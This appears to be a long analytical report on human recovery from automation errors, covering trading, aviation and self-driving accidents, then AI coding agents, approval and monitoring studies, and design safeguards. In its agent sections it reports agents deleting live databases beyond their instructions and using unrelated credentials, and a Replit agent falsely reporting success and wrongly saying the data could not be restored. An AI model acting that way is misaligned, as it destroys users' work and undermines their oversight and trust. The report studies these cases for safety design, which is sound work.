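After the market opened, Knight's software made about 1,500 unwanted trades a second, so staff could not have prevented the first ones, but they could have prevented most of the later ones. They could have prevented all of them by reading the emails earlier that morning and fixing the eighth server.

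The previous Lion Air crew recovered from the same fault on the same 737 MAX, so recovery was possible. This doesn't show that most crews would have recovered, because one recovery in three flights is statistically consistent with a true recovery rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The three flights also differed, since the false reading was much larger on the Ethiopian aircraft.

The Ethiopian crew's case is harder to classify. They appear to have found the right switches, but only after MCAS had put the aircraft out of balance. A crew that fully reversed MCAS's first movement before using the switches would have been in a better position. The recorded data do not show how many ordinary crews would have done this while the column shook and the instruments conflicted.

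Investigators can establish that a correct action was available to a well-prepared operator, but regulators also need to know how often ordinary operators would find it in time. Only tests with realistic alarms can show this. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for checking designers' assumptions about operators in this way, and to require manufacturers to consider every alarm that might accompany a fault.

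### What accident reports cannot show

Because investigators rarely write up successful recoveries, accident reports alone cannot show which factors make recovery less likely. Suppose that automation makes 1,000 serious errors and operators recover from 990 of them. Investigators study the other ten and find that the operator was distracted in eight. This looks like strong evidence that distraction prevents recovery, but it depends on how many of the successful operators were also distracted:

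| Distracted operators among the 990 recoveries | Failure rate when distracted | Failure rate when attentive |
|---|---|---|
| 99 (10%) | 8 of 107, or 7.5% | 2 of 893, or 0.2% |
| 792 (80%) | 8 of 800, or 1% | 2 of 200, or 1% |

Distraction makes failure more than 30 times as likely in the first row and makes no difference in the second, but the ten accident reports would be the same in both.

Individual reports can still explain a single accident well. The evidence that distraction mattered in Tempe comes from camera recordings, sight lines and braking tests rather than accident counts. It shows what an attentive driver could have done, but not how often other safety drivers looked away at a dangerous moment without harm, or looked up and took over in time.

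Investigators sometimes find uneventful cases when they search for them after an accident. The ATSB learned of two other occasions when an air data unit had the same kind of fault, and neither caused a dive. One involved the same unit on the same aircraft two years earlier. The Lion Air flight before the crash is so well documented largely because the aircraft crashed on the next flight. If engineers had repaired the sensor between the two flights, the first crew's recovery might have been recorded only in a maintenance log.

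A flight recorder also gives little insight into a crew's reasoning. Data from the Ethiopian flight suggest that someone reconnected the electric trim, but they don't show why. The pilots may have wanted to raise the nose, and the brief nose-up commands support this explanation, but investigators could not ask them.

### How responsibility was assigned

Investigators and courts examine accidents for different purposes. The NTSB looks for causes to prevent another accident. It does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its findings can still influence how the public sees the people involved, because it names a "probable cause" and lists other factors separately.

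In the Tempe case, the NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of its drivers and inadequate measures against complacency. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. According to Streetsblog SF's *Report Ubers Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), prosecutors filed no criminal charges against Uber or its officials, and the company settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors did charge the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

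There is a good case for holding the driver responsible. Watching the road was her main job, she had completed three weeks of training, and company policy banned phones. She also had a real chance to control the outcome, which van Paassen and colleagues look for. In the last few seconds, she had a clear view, working controls and enough time.

The case for holding Uber responsible concerns the months before the crash. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency, and Uber had reason to expect it. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy, but it usually checked the videos only after someone reported a problem. If each driver is attentive 95% of the time, the company can predict that a driver will be looking away during about one hazard in 20, even if it can't predict which driver. Only Uber could have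 responded to that risk by keeping a second person in the car or leaving Volvo's braking system on.

These arguments are compatible, because the driver's choice to watch a television show does not excuse the company's failure to plan for distraction. But only the driver faced criminal liability. CSET describes a wider American tendency to treat road safety as the individual's responsibility, and quotes the transport researcher David Zipper, who objects that blaming road users implies nobody else could have prevented a crash.

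Responsibility for the 737 MAX accidents fell much more heavily on the designer. The NTSB's recommendations concerned Boeing's assumptions and the FAA's certification rules, and its chairman stressed in a statement that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. Indonesian investigators attributed the Lion Air crash not only to design flaws but also to inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019), and listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019). The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* examined earlier decisions, including Boeing's rejection of an indicator light for MCAS and the FAA's delegation of certification work.

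The SEC penalised Knight, not the technician who missed the eighth server. A market access rule required brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, so the firm had a legal duty to limit the effects of such a slip. The SEC noted that a written procedure requiring a second person to check the update could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier error, when the firm traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss from the incomplete update brought the firm close to bankruptcy. The fine was less than 3% of that loss, and Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

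The Qantas investigation found a design flaw but did not find that anyone had broken a safety standard. The A330 fleet and the closely related A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with one known dive of this kind. Although that rate was within the limit that regulators allowed for a hazard of that severity, Airbus redesigned the software.

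## How do people manage the errors of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, software that generates text, chooses actions and carries them out through other programs. Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents concerns coding agents, which write and change software. Developers use coding agents heavily. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

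### The agent's working cycle

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a web page that has stopped showing customers' names. The agent gathers information, plans, acts and checks the result, and repeats this cycle until the task appears finished or someone stops it. It acts through tool calls, which are instructions to other programs, for example to open a file or run a command.

| Step | Stage of automation | Example |
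|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Information acquisition | The agent opens the error log and the page's code |
| Interpret it | Information analysis | The model infers that the page is looking for the names in the wrong column of the database |
| Plan | Decision selection | The model chooses to correct the page and leave the database alone |
| Call a tool | Action implementation | The agent edits the file |
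| Check the result | Information acquisition and analysis again | The agent reloads the page and looks for the names |

An agent that can run commands can do almost anything the user's account permits, whereas an infusion pump can deliver only the drugs that someone has loaded. The check at the end of the agent's cycle is also less reliable than it looks, because the same model interprets both the problem and the result. If the model treats a live database as a test copy, it can plan, act and check on that basis without any tool reporting a fault.

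The user's settings determine the level of automation. When Claude Code asks for approval before each command, it is at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. With approval prompts off, it acts at once and the user sees the result afterwards, which is closer to level 7. A user can also ask for a plan and approve it before work starts, which involves them in decision selection but not in every action that follows.

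### Four kinds of error

A plan can be wrong even if every step in it would work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude then planned to publish it on a public code-sharing site.

In another case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude correctly planned to assign a role, but its tool call selected one with full administrative control of the account. An automatic check blocked the action in both cases.

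An agent can also act beyond its instructions or falsely report success. A coding agent from the software company Replit did both in July 2025. It changed a database after its user had forbidden changes without permission. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, it had earlier wrongly stated in a performance report that almost all systems were working.

One event can involve several of these kinds of error. Assigning the administrative role, for example, also went beyond what the person had asked for. The distinctions still help identify where a person could catch the error. Someone reading the plan might notice that a report is about to become public, but a plan to "assign a billing role" would look correct until someone read the name of the role.

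### Replit's deletion of a database

The user was Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin had not realised that the app used the same database for testing and for live data. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

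Lemkin learned of the deletion from the agent. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces a message stating that the database "appears empty" and that something had cleared it since his last login. Lemkin had to ask whether the agent had deleted the data without permission before it replied that it had.

In its output, the agent then attributed the deletion to panic at seeing empty query results. Many news reports repeated this as a confession, but the model generated this text after the event, and it is not a record of what caused the command. It also doesn't explain why the database looked empty before the agent ran the command that supposedly emptied it.

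The agent also wrongly stated that Lemkin could not restore the database. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already stated that the function covered database changes. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin did so himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credited Replit.

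The app was a demonstration with real data. Heise put Lemkin's loss at about 100 hours of work, but he could have lost much more by believing the agent. He told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

### PocketOS's deletion of a database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

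The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login credentials did not match. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. To delete it, the agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete data.

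The agent therefore chose the wrong plan, aimed it at the wrong target, and went beyond its instructions. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. Even a person watching the screen would have had only nine seconds to notice.

Crane does not explain how he discovered the loss, but within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive. The backups also seemed to be gone, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

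Railway had kept separate backups elsewhere and recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive were in contact. Yet more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, and it has since added the same delay to deletions requested by programs.

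Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about some of the causes. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but acknowledged that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious.

Both deletions were reversible, but the operators had good reason to think otherwise. They noticed the loss fairly quickly and restoring the data was simple, but they lost time, and nearly lost data, because they did not know what they could still undo. In Lemkin's case the misleading information came from the agent, and in Crane's it came partly from the host's display.

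*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reports that an agent with access to the production server erased a finished television season, which then could not air.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Incidents like these become public because something went badly wrong, so usage data gives a better idea of ordinary supervision. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of Claude Code, which jc-aiwiki summarises. New users let the agent run without approving its actions individually in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between user messages), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

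Both trends are consistent with people changing how they supervise. In the terms used for the Airbus fuel computer, experienced users move from management by consent to management by exception, so they have to interrupt a bad action instead of refusing it.

The data does not show that experienced users catch more errors, because people also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds. Users with 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the average beginner at the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study as reprinted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default. Part of the rise may therefore reflect people learning to change a setting they had never wanted.

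In later figures from Anthropic, people approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of its plans. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, another article from Anthropic, attributes such choices to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

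A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people review requests carelessly. If one request in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The 3% that people reject could include every harmful request or none. The higher rejection rate for plans is also ambiguous, because users may reject a sound plan when they prefer a different one. Researchers can measure how well people catch errors only if they know which requests are harmful.

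### An experiment on catching dangerous commands

Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a general coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

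Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more requests. Each tester faced a single dangerous command, so this was a test of first failures, with far more participants than most such tests. The margin of error for the 13.6% is about 2 percentage points.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a system in which a separate model checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The overlap shows how little the testers would have added:

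| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so those commands were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

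Several features of the experiment may have made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was deleted. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most Claude Code users in August 2026. The catch rates also leave out false alarms. A reviewer who refused every command would score 100%, so a fair comparison would also need to show how many safe commands the testers and auto mode each stopped.

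The fall from 17% to 5% is the result most relevant to older research because it resembles complacency. But tiredness or differences between people could also produce it. Testers who click through requests quickly reach their fiftieth sooner, so unless the researchers chose the position of the dangerous command at random, the later results may include more of the careless testers.

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves before important changes to live systems. This makes sense if the reviewer sees a few important requests and has time to read them. The experiment gives little reason to rely on a reviewer who has already approved 50 routine requests.

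### Reviewing the code that agents write

Software teams have another chance to catch errors because a coding agent's changes usually do not take effect immediately. The developer submits them as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a colleague can examine before merging it into the main program. Reviewers then have time to think, provided there are not too many requests.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3. The median request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

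Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each person's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.5 to 2.09. The range is wide because much of the growth in early 2026 occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers could not tell from the data how much of it AI had caused.

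Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests in the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

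The evidence from He and colleagues suggests that workload explains this decline better than too much trust in AI does. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were no less likely than others to get a human review. After the June 2025 target, the AI-labelled ones also received about 9% more comments than others of similar size. Reviewers seem to have taken AI-written changes seriously when they looked at them, but they looked at a smaller share of all changes.

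Public projects show a somewhat different pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. The fall in both groups also suggests that reviewers were short of time, though some changes with no sign of AI use may have been AI-assisted. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made jointly by people and AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review.

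### What a revert rate can miss

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, declined slightly. Developers submitted more reverts than before, but their total output grew faster. A rise in the share might have suggested that reviewers were missing more errors, so the researchers reasonably took the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also warned that the measure does not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

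A revert happens only if a change has a defect, someone notices it, and that person chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it:

revert rate = share with a defect × share of those noticed × share of those reverted

Suppose that 6% of changes have a defect, developers notice half of the defects, and they revert half of the changes with defects they notice. The revert rate is 1.5%. If review becomes less thorough, so that 10% of changes have a defect and developers notice only 30% of the defects, but they still revert half of the changes with defects they notice, the revert rate is still 1.5%. The number of unnoticed defects per 1,000 changes has risen from 30 to 70. If the company also makes 3.1 times as many changes, there are 217 unnoticed defects in the time that it used to take to make 1,000 changes, up from 30.

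These numbers are invented, and the study does not show that this happened. But with less human review, more defects could go unnoticed, which would lower the revert rate even if there were no fewer defects. Automated review could also have made up for this by catching defects that people used to catch.

Developers often repair a defect with a new change rather than reverting the old one. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He et al. could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. That check would miss a defect that a colleague fixed or that was discovered a month later.

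Delay matters particularly because output was highest at the end of the study, and developers had the least time to find defects in that later work. The rate also gives a trivial mistake the same weight as one that stops the whole service. It would not have counted the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, because in both cases the agent acted directly on a database and there was no pull request to revert.

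### Which earlier findings researchers have tested on agents

Research on pilots, plant operators and drivers suggests how people might respond to agents' errors, but the studies of agents test only a few of those suggestions:

| Finding from earlier automation | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|
| People check less when automation is usually right | Anthropic's experiment gives partial support, but did not separate complacency from fatigue |
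| High workload makes errors harder to catch | He and colleagues saw human review decline as volume grew, but did not measure how many errors reviewers caught |
| People accept wrong advice even after opening the evidence against it | Extrapolated: Anthropic reported what testers approved, not what they read |
| People recover less well as automation takes over later stages | Extrapolated: none of these studies measured recovery at different degrees of automation |
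| People lose skill at tasks they stop doing | Extrapolated: these studies did not ask developers to work without AI again |

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm. Serious harm the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also concerns how often harm occurred, whereas the trade-off found with earlier automation concerns how well people cope after harm occurs.

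An experiment could test that trade-off by having an agent delete the same simulated database for three groups of developers. Before the deletion, one group would have approved every action, another only the plan, and the third nothing. Researchers could measure how long each group took to notice the deletion, whether they believed the agent's explanation, and how much data they recovered.

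## What makes recovery more likely?

Operators recover only if they notice, explain and correct an error before its harm becomes irreversible. Good displays and training can help them do this faster. Approval steps, limits on the automation's authority and ways of undoing its actions give them more time, or reduce the harm when nobody steps in. Automating less can also help, but it gives up some of the automation's benefits.

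### Automating less

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offered a method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares expected values, which are average results over many occasions. The method requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine, the costs and benefits of wrong and correct decisions, and the probability of a failure. If correct decisions cost nothing, the average cost of giving the job to either one is

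P(failure) × P(miss) × C(miss) + P(no failure) × P(false alarm) × C(false alarm)

where P is probability and C is cost.

Suppose a nurse misses 20% of dangerous drops in blood pressure and raises a false alarm on 1% of other occasions, while a monitor misses only 2% but raises a false alarm on 5%. Suppose also that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If dangerous drops occur on 1% of occasions, the average harm per occasion, counting a false alarm as 1, is 0.21 for the nurse and 0.07 for the monitor, so the monitor is the better choice. If they occur on 0.1% of occasions, the averages are 0.03 and 0.05, so the nurse is the better choice. The monitor's error rates are the same in both cases, but when dangerous drops are this rare, its extra false alarms do more harm than the misses it prevents would have done.

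The break-even calculation for automation that acts is the same for costs as for time. If a system saves 1 unit each time it is right and loses 5,000 units each time it is wrong, it produces a net saving on average only if it errs less than once in 5,001 runs, because each error cancels the savings from 5,000 correct runs.

Showing that a system is this reliable takes a lot of testing. A system that averaged one error in 5,001 runs would have an 82% chance of completing 1,000 runs without an error. The hospital would need about 15,000 consecutive runs without an error to rule out that error rate with 95% confidence.

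Good recovery lowers the reliability the system needs. If operators catch 90% of the errors and hold the loss from each to 50 units, while each missed error loses 5,000, the average loss per error is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 545 units. The system then yields a net gain if it errs less than once in 546 runs.

A less automated design may be the better choice. Suppose one version of the system acts by itself and saves 1 unit per correct run, but operators recover from only half of its errors. Another version only recommends actions and saves half a unit per correct run, but operators reject 90% of its errors. If an error that operators catch causes no loss and one they miss loses 5,000 units, the average loss per error is 2,500 units for the first version and 500 for the second. The first version is better only if both err less than about once in 4,000 runs.

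These results depend on the accuracy of the recovery rates used to calculate them, and the experiments on degree of automation mostly show the direction of the effect on recovery, not its size. A design can also have a good average outcome but still risk a disaster that a hospital could never accept. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and a hospital might instead choose the design with the least harmful worst outcome.

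Automating less also gives people more work, which can make recovery less likely, as it did in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. A nurse who has to choose and set every infusion for six patients might know each patient better but have less time to deal with an error.

Operators can also alternate between automatic and manual work. The FAA's 2003 design standard for automation recommends periods of manual control during long stretches of automatic operation, to maintain skills and improve monitoring. It also recommends limiting pure monitoring to 20 minutes at a time, because people's monitoring began to worsen within that time in laboratory studies. However, during the manual periods, people do work that the machine may do better. Staff on many hospital wards would also struggle to change tasks every 20 minutes.

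### Approval and veto periods

If the operator doesn't respond, an action that needs approval waits, and one with only a veto period goes ahead. The difference is greatest when people are busy. Suppose a nurse can look at only 60% of the software's proposals before a veto period ends, and rejects 80% of the wrong ones after looking at them:

| | Approval required | Veto period |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong treatments that go ahead | 20% | 52% |
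| Correct treatments that start late because the nurse is busy | 40% | None |

Requiring a person's approval before the automation gives a treatment is better when the treatment can wait. Letting the automation proceed unless a person vetoes it within a set period may be better when delay is more dangerous than an occasional wrong treatment.

The example assumes that the nurse checks equally carefully under both arrangements, which may not be true. If a nurse approved requests as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused about one dangerous command in seven, 86% of wrong treatments would go ahead even when approval was required. Lorenz and colleagues found that people checked more with a veto, but differences in time pressure make this result hard to interpret.

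For a waiting period to work, the operator must have time to judge the proposal, and the action must be able to wait that long:

time to notice and judge the proposal < waiting period < time the action can safely wait

If the nurse needs 45 seconds and the patient can safely wait two minutes, a 90-second waiting period gives the nurse enough time without endangering the patient. If the patient can wait only 30 seconds, no waiting period can do both, because a 30-second veto period would end before the nurse had judged the treatment. Requiring approval would stop a wrong drug from starting, but a patient who needed the drug would get worse during the wait. The nurse would then be under pressure to approve without checking, because refusing or waiting would no longer be safe.

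The FAA standard advises against automation that can block a person's command without giving them a way to override it, except when the person has too little time to decide.

An automated system also has to alert its operator when a waiting period begins. Uber's test car in Tempe gave no signal when its one-second hold on braking began, so the hold delayed braking without prompting anyone to act.

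### What a display should convey

Mumaw's *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what pilots should be able to learn from the displays and controls of an aircraft's automatic flight systems. Each item has an equivalent for an infusion pump:

| What the interface should convey | What the pump's screen might show |
|---|---|
| The automation's state | Automatic mode is on, and the drug is running |
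| Its current targets | The pump is holding systolic pressure at 110 |
| Its limits in reaching them | The pump is at its maximum rate and cannot raise the pressure further |
| Whether it is approaching an operational boundary | The patient will reach the highest permitted dose in ten minutes |
| Whether its data are valid | Two pressure sensors disagree |
| Whether the situation is reasonable overall | The dose has doubled in an hour while the pressure has stayed the same |
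| How to intervene | "Hold" keeps the present rate, and stopping suddenly is dangerous |

The check on whether the situation is reasonable matters most when every component is working. If a pump keeps raising the dose and this masks a patient's bleeding, its data are valid and it is meeting its target, so only the rising dose would reveal the problem. On the Air Transat flight, a computer could likewise have checked continuously for missing fuel.

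Mumaw supports the list with examples from aviation in which pilots lacked this information, but the examples don't show how much faster pilots would recover with it. If the screens showed everything, a nurse with six pumps would have 42 items to track, so a good screen would highlight some of them only when they changed.

Under the FAA standard, a warning that automation is about to fail should also come early enough for the operator to adjust to the extra work. When several related alarms go off, the standard is that the system should show which event came first. That information could have helped the 737 MAX crews, who faced several alarms from one faulty sensor, though the first alarm does not always identify the cause.

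### Experiments on transparency

Researchers call automation transparent if its users can see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on the subject in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. The benefits depended on what participants had to do:

| Participants' task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
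|---|---|---|
| Respond to the automation's proposals | 6 | Three found better acceptance of correct proposals and rejection of wrong ones, and none found extra workload |
| Supervise the automation and step in | 5 | Mostly better performance, with equal or lower workload in all but one |
| Only monitor | 6 | Unclear, because only one measured performance |

Overall, these results are encouraging for a nurse who has to approve treatments or take over from a pump. But 12 of the 17 experiments tested people who were not experts in the task, and some had as few as ten participants.

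The review includes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the control room screens showed automatic activity next to the equipment concerned, and operators responded faster to problems and reported less workload. Their situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where spoken messages included the reason for an equipment failure as well as what had failed.

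The third experiment used more advanced automation, which could run the whole plant and showed its activity on separate screens. Operators performed no better overall and detected fewer departures from normal operation. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the automation had changed as well as the screens, so the experiment could not show which was responsible.

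An accurate explanation can also fail to stop people following bad advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had recommended that an aid show when its confidence is low. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested this with 56 psychology students who steered a simulated ship away from collisions. An aid recommended which way to turn and was wrong on 8 of the 32 occasions when the ship had to turn. Half the students also saw how confident the aid was.

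Students who saw the confidence figure followed 60.6% of the wrong recommendations, and the others followed 51.3%. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.27), and the 95% confidence interval implied by the standard errors runs from about 8 percentage points lower to 26 points higher with the figure. A moderate benefit is therefore unlikely, but a sizeable harm remains possible. The researchers' Bayes factor is weak evidence of no effect, because the data were only about 2.2 times as likely if the figure had no effect as if it had one.

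The figures themselves may explain part of the result:

| Difficulty of the problem | Confidence shown | How often the aid was right |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% |
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |

The confidence figures covered a narrow range, and they were too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones. Even on hard problems, the aid was right 59% of the time, so students had reason to reject its advice only when they could do better on their own. A figure that fell to 20% when the aid was probably wrong might have had more effect. But an aid can show such a figure only if it can detect its own mistakes, in which case it should usually change its recommendation.

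Explaining an aid's reasoning beforehand seems more promising. In another experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 students learned that the aid considered the rules of navigation as well as safety and efficiency. They followed 72% of its correct recommendations to turn, compared with 66% of recommendations to turn in an earlier study. They followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, down from 85% in the earlier study. However, the earlier aid had not used the rules, so the better explanation was not the only change.

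The positive results still matter. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, cited by Pharmer and colleagues, found that transparency improved accuracy by a large amount and speed by a medium amount. Transparency also made people depend on automation more, which helps when the automation is right but may make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

### Experiencing failures in training

Training can move a person's first failure to a simulator, where it hurts nobody.

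Manzey and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied the effect of such training. Participants supervised the simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and suggested what to do. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it, compared with 75% in a similar experiment from the same year. In both experiments, most of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had not fully checked it, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to skip the checks.

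Experiencing a failure therefore seems to make people check more, which gives them a chance to catch errors. But people can look at contradictory readings without taking them in, so training may also need to teach them to compare what they see with the aid's output, for example by asking them to make their own diagnosis before they look at the aid's.

In a second experiment, on how people come to rely on an aid, Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected participants more strongly than a run of correct advice did. A few failures in training therefore have a strong effect, perhaps too strong if the aid is nearly always right. According to the FAA standard, people find it harder to regain trust after a failure than to develop it initially.

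More checking also takes time. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases and each check takes 30 seconds, nurses spend 50 minutes checking for every error they could catch. That is worthwhile if the error could kill a patient, but not if it would only delay a routine test. Training that explains where the aid is weak, which the standard recommends, would let nurses focus their checks on the patients most likely to get a wrong diagnosis.

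The standard also recommends practice in doing the task without automation and in switching between automated and manual work. It cautions that early training about automation bias may reduce commission errors by new users, but is less likely to reduce errors by experts or failures to notice a problem. Experienced staff may therefore need regular practice with realistic failures, and hospitals would have to give them time away from the ward for it.

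### Limiting what the automation can do

Limits on automation work even if the operator is slow, distracted or mistaken. A cap on authority sets the largest action that the automation can take by itself. With a cap,

harm = the smaller of (rate of harm × time to stop it) and (cap)

If a pump with no dose cap wrongly delivers 5 milligrams of a drug a minute and the nurse takes eight minutes to stop it, the patient receives 40 milligrams. A cap of 15 milligrams would limit the dose to that amount even if the nurse never came. But the cap would also interrupt treatment for patients who need 40 milligrams, because the pump would have to stop after three minutes until someone approved more.

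A limit on an automated system's actions must apply to their total as well as to each one. The original MCAS moved the stabiliser by a limited amount each time, but its repeated movements added up. Designers must also connect the limit to the software that carries out the actions, which Knight Capital had not done.

For an AI agent, restricting permissions is the equivalent of a cap. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a database but not delete it. Anthropic's auto mode instead relies on a model to recognise each dangerous command, and the model missed about one in nine in the company's test. Commands that look harmless can get past both people and models. A token that could not delete anything would have protected PocketOS's database however reasonable the agent's command looked. But someone has to know in advance which permissions each task requires, and an agent with too few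 will keep stopping to ask for more.

Staged execution divides an action into small parts, with a check after each. If there are *n* equal stages and each check has a probability *d* of catching an error, the average share of a wrong action that takes place is

[1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ] / (*n* × *d*)

If an action is split into ten equal stages, and a check after each stage has a 50% chance of catching an error, an average of 20% of a wrong action takes place before it is stopped. If the chance is only 10%, the share rises to 65%. A real system might do worse, because a check that misses an error once may miss it every time. Stages also help only if the effect of an error appears before the next stage begins. An agent that changes 100 customer records and then tests the website can find a formatting error, but not a wrong address that nobody will notice until a parcel goes missing.

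Checkpoints are saved copies of a system's earlier state. With one copy a day, undoing an error that happens at a random time loses 12 hours of work on average, if someone notices the error at once. If nobody notices for three days, every copy made since the error may contain it, so the company needs a copy at least three days old. The automation should also have no way to delete the copies.

An undo function restores an earlier state or delays a permanent change to give people time to object. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works like a long veto period, except that the data disappears from normal use immediately, so its owner is likely to notice. Operators also need to know that they can still undo the action, as the Replit and PocketOS deletions showed.

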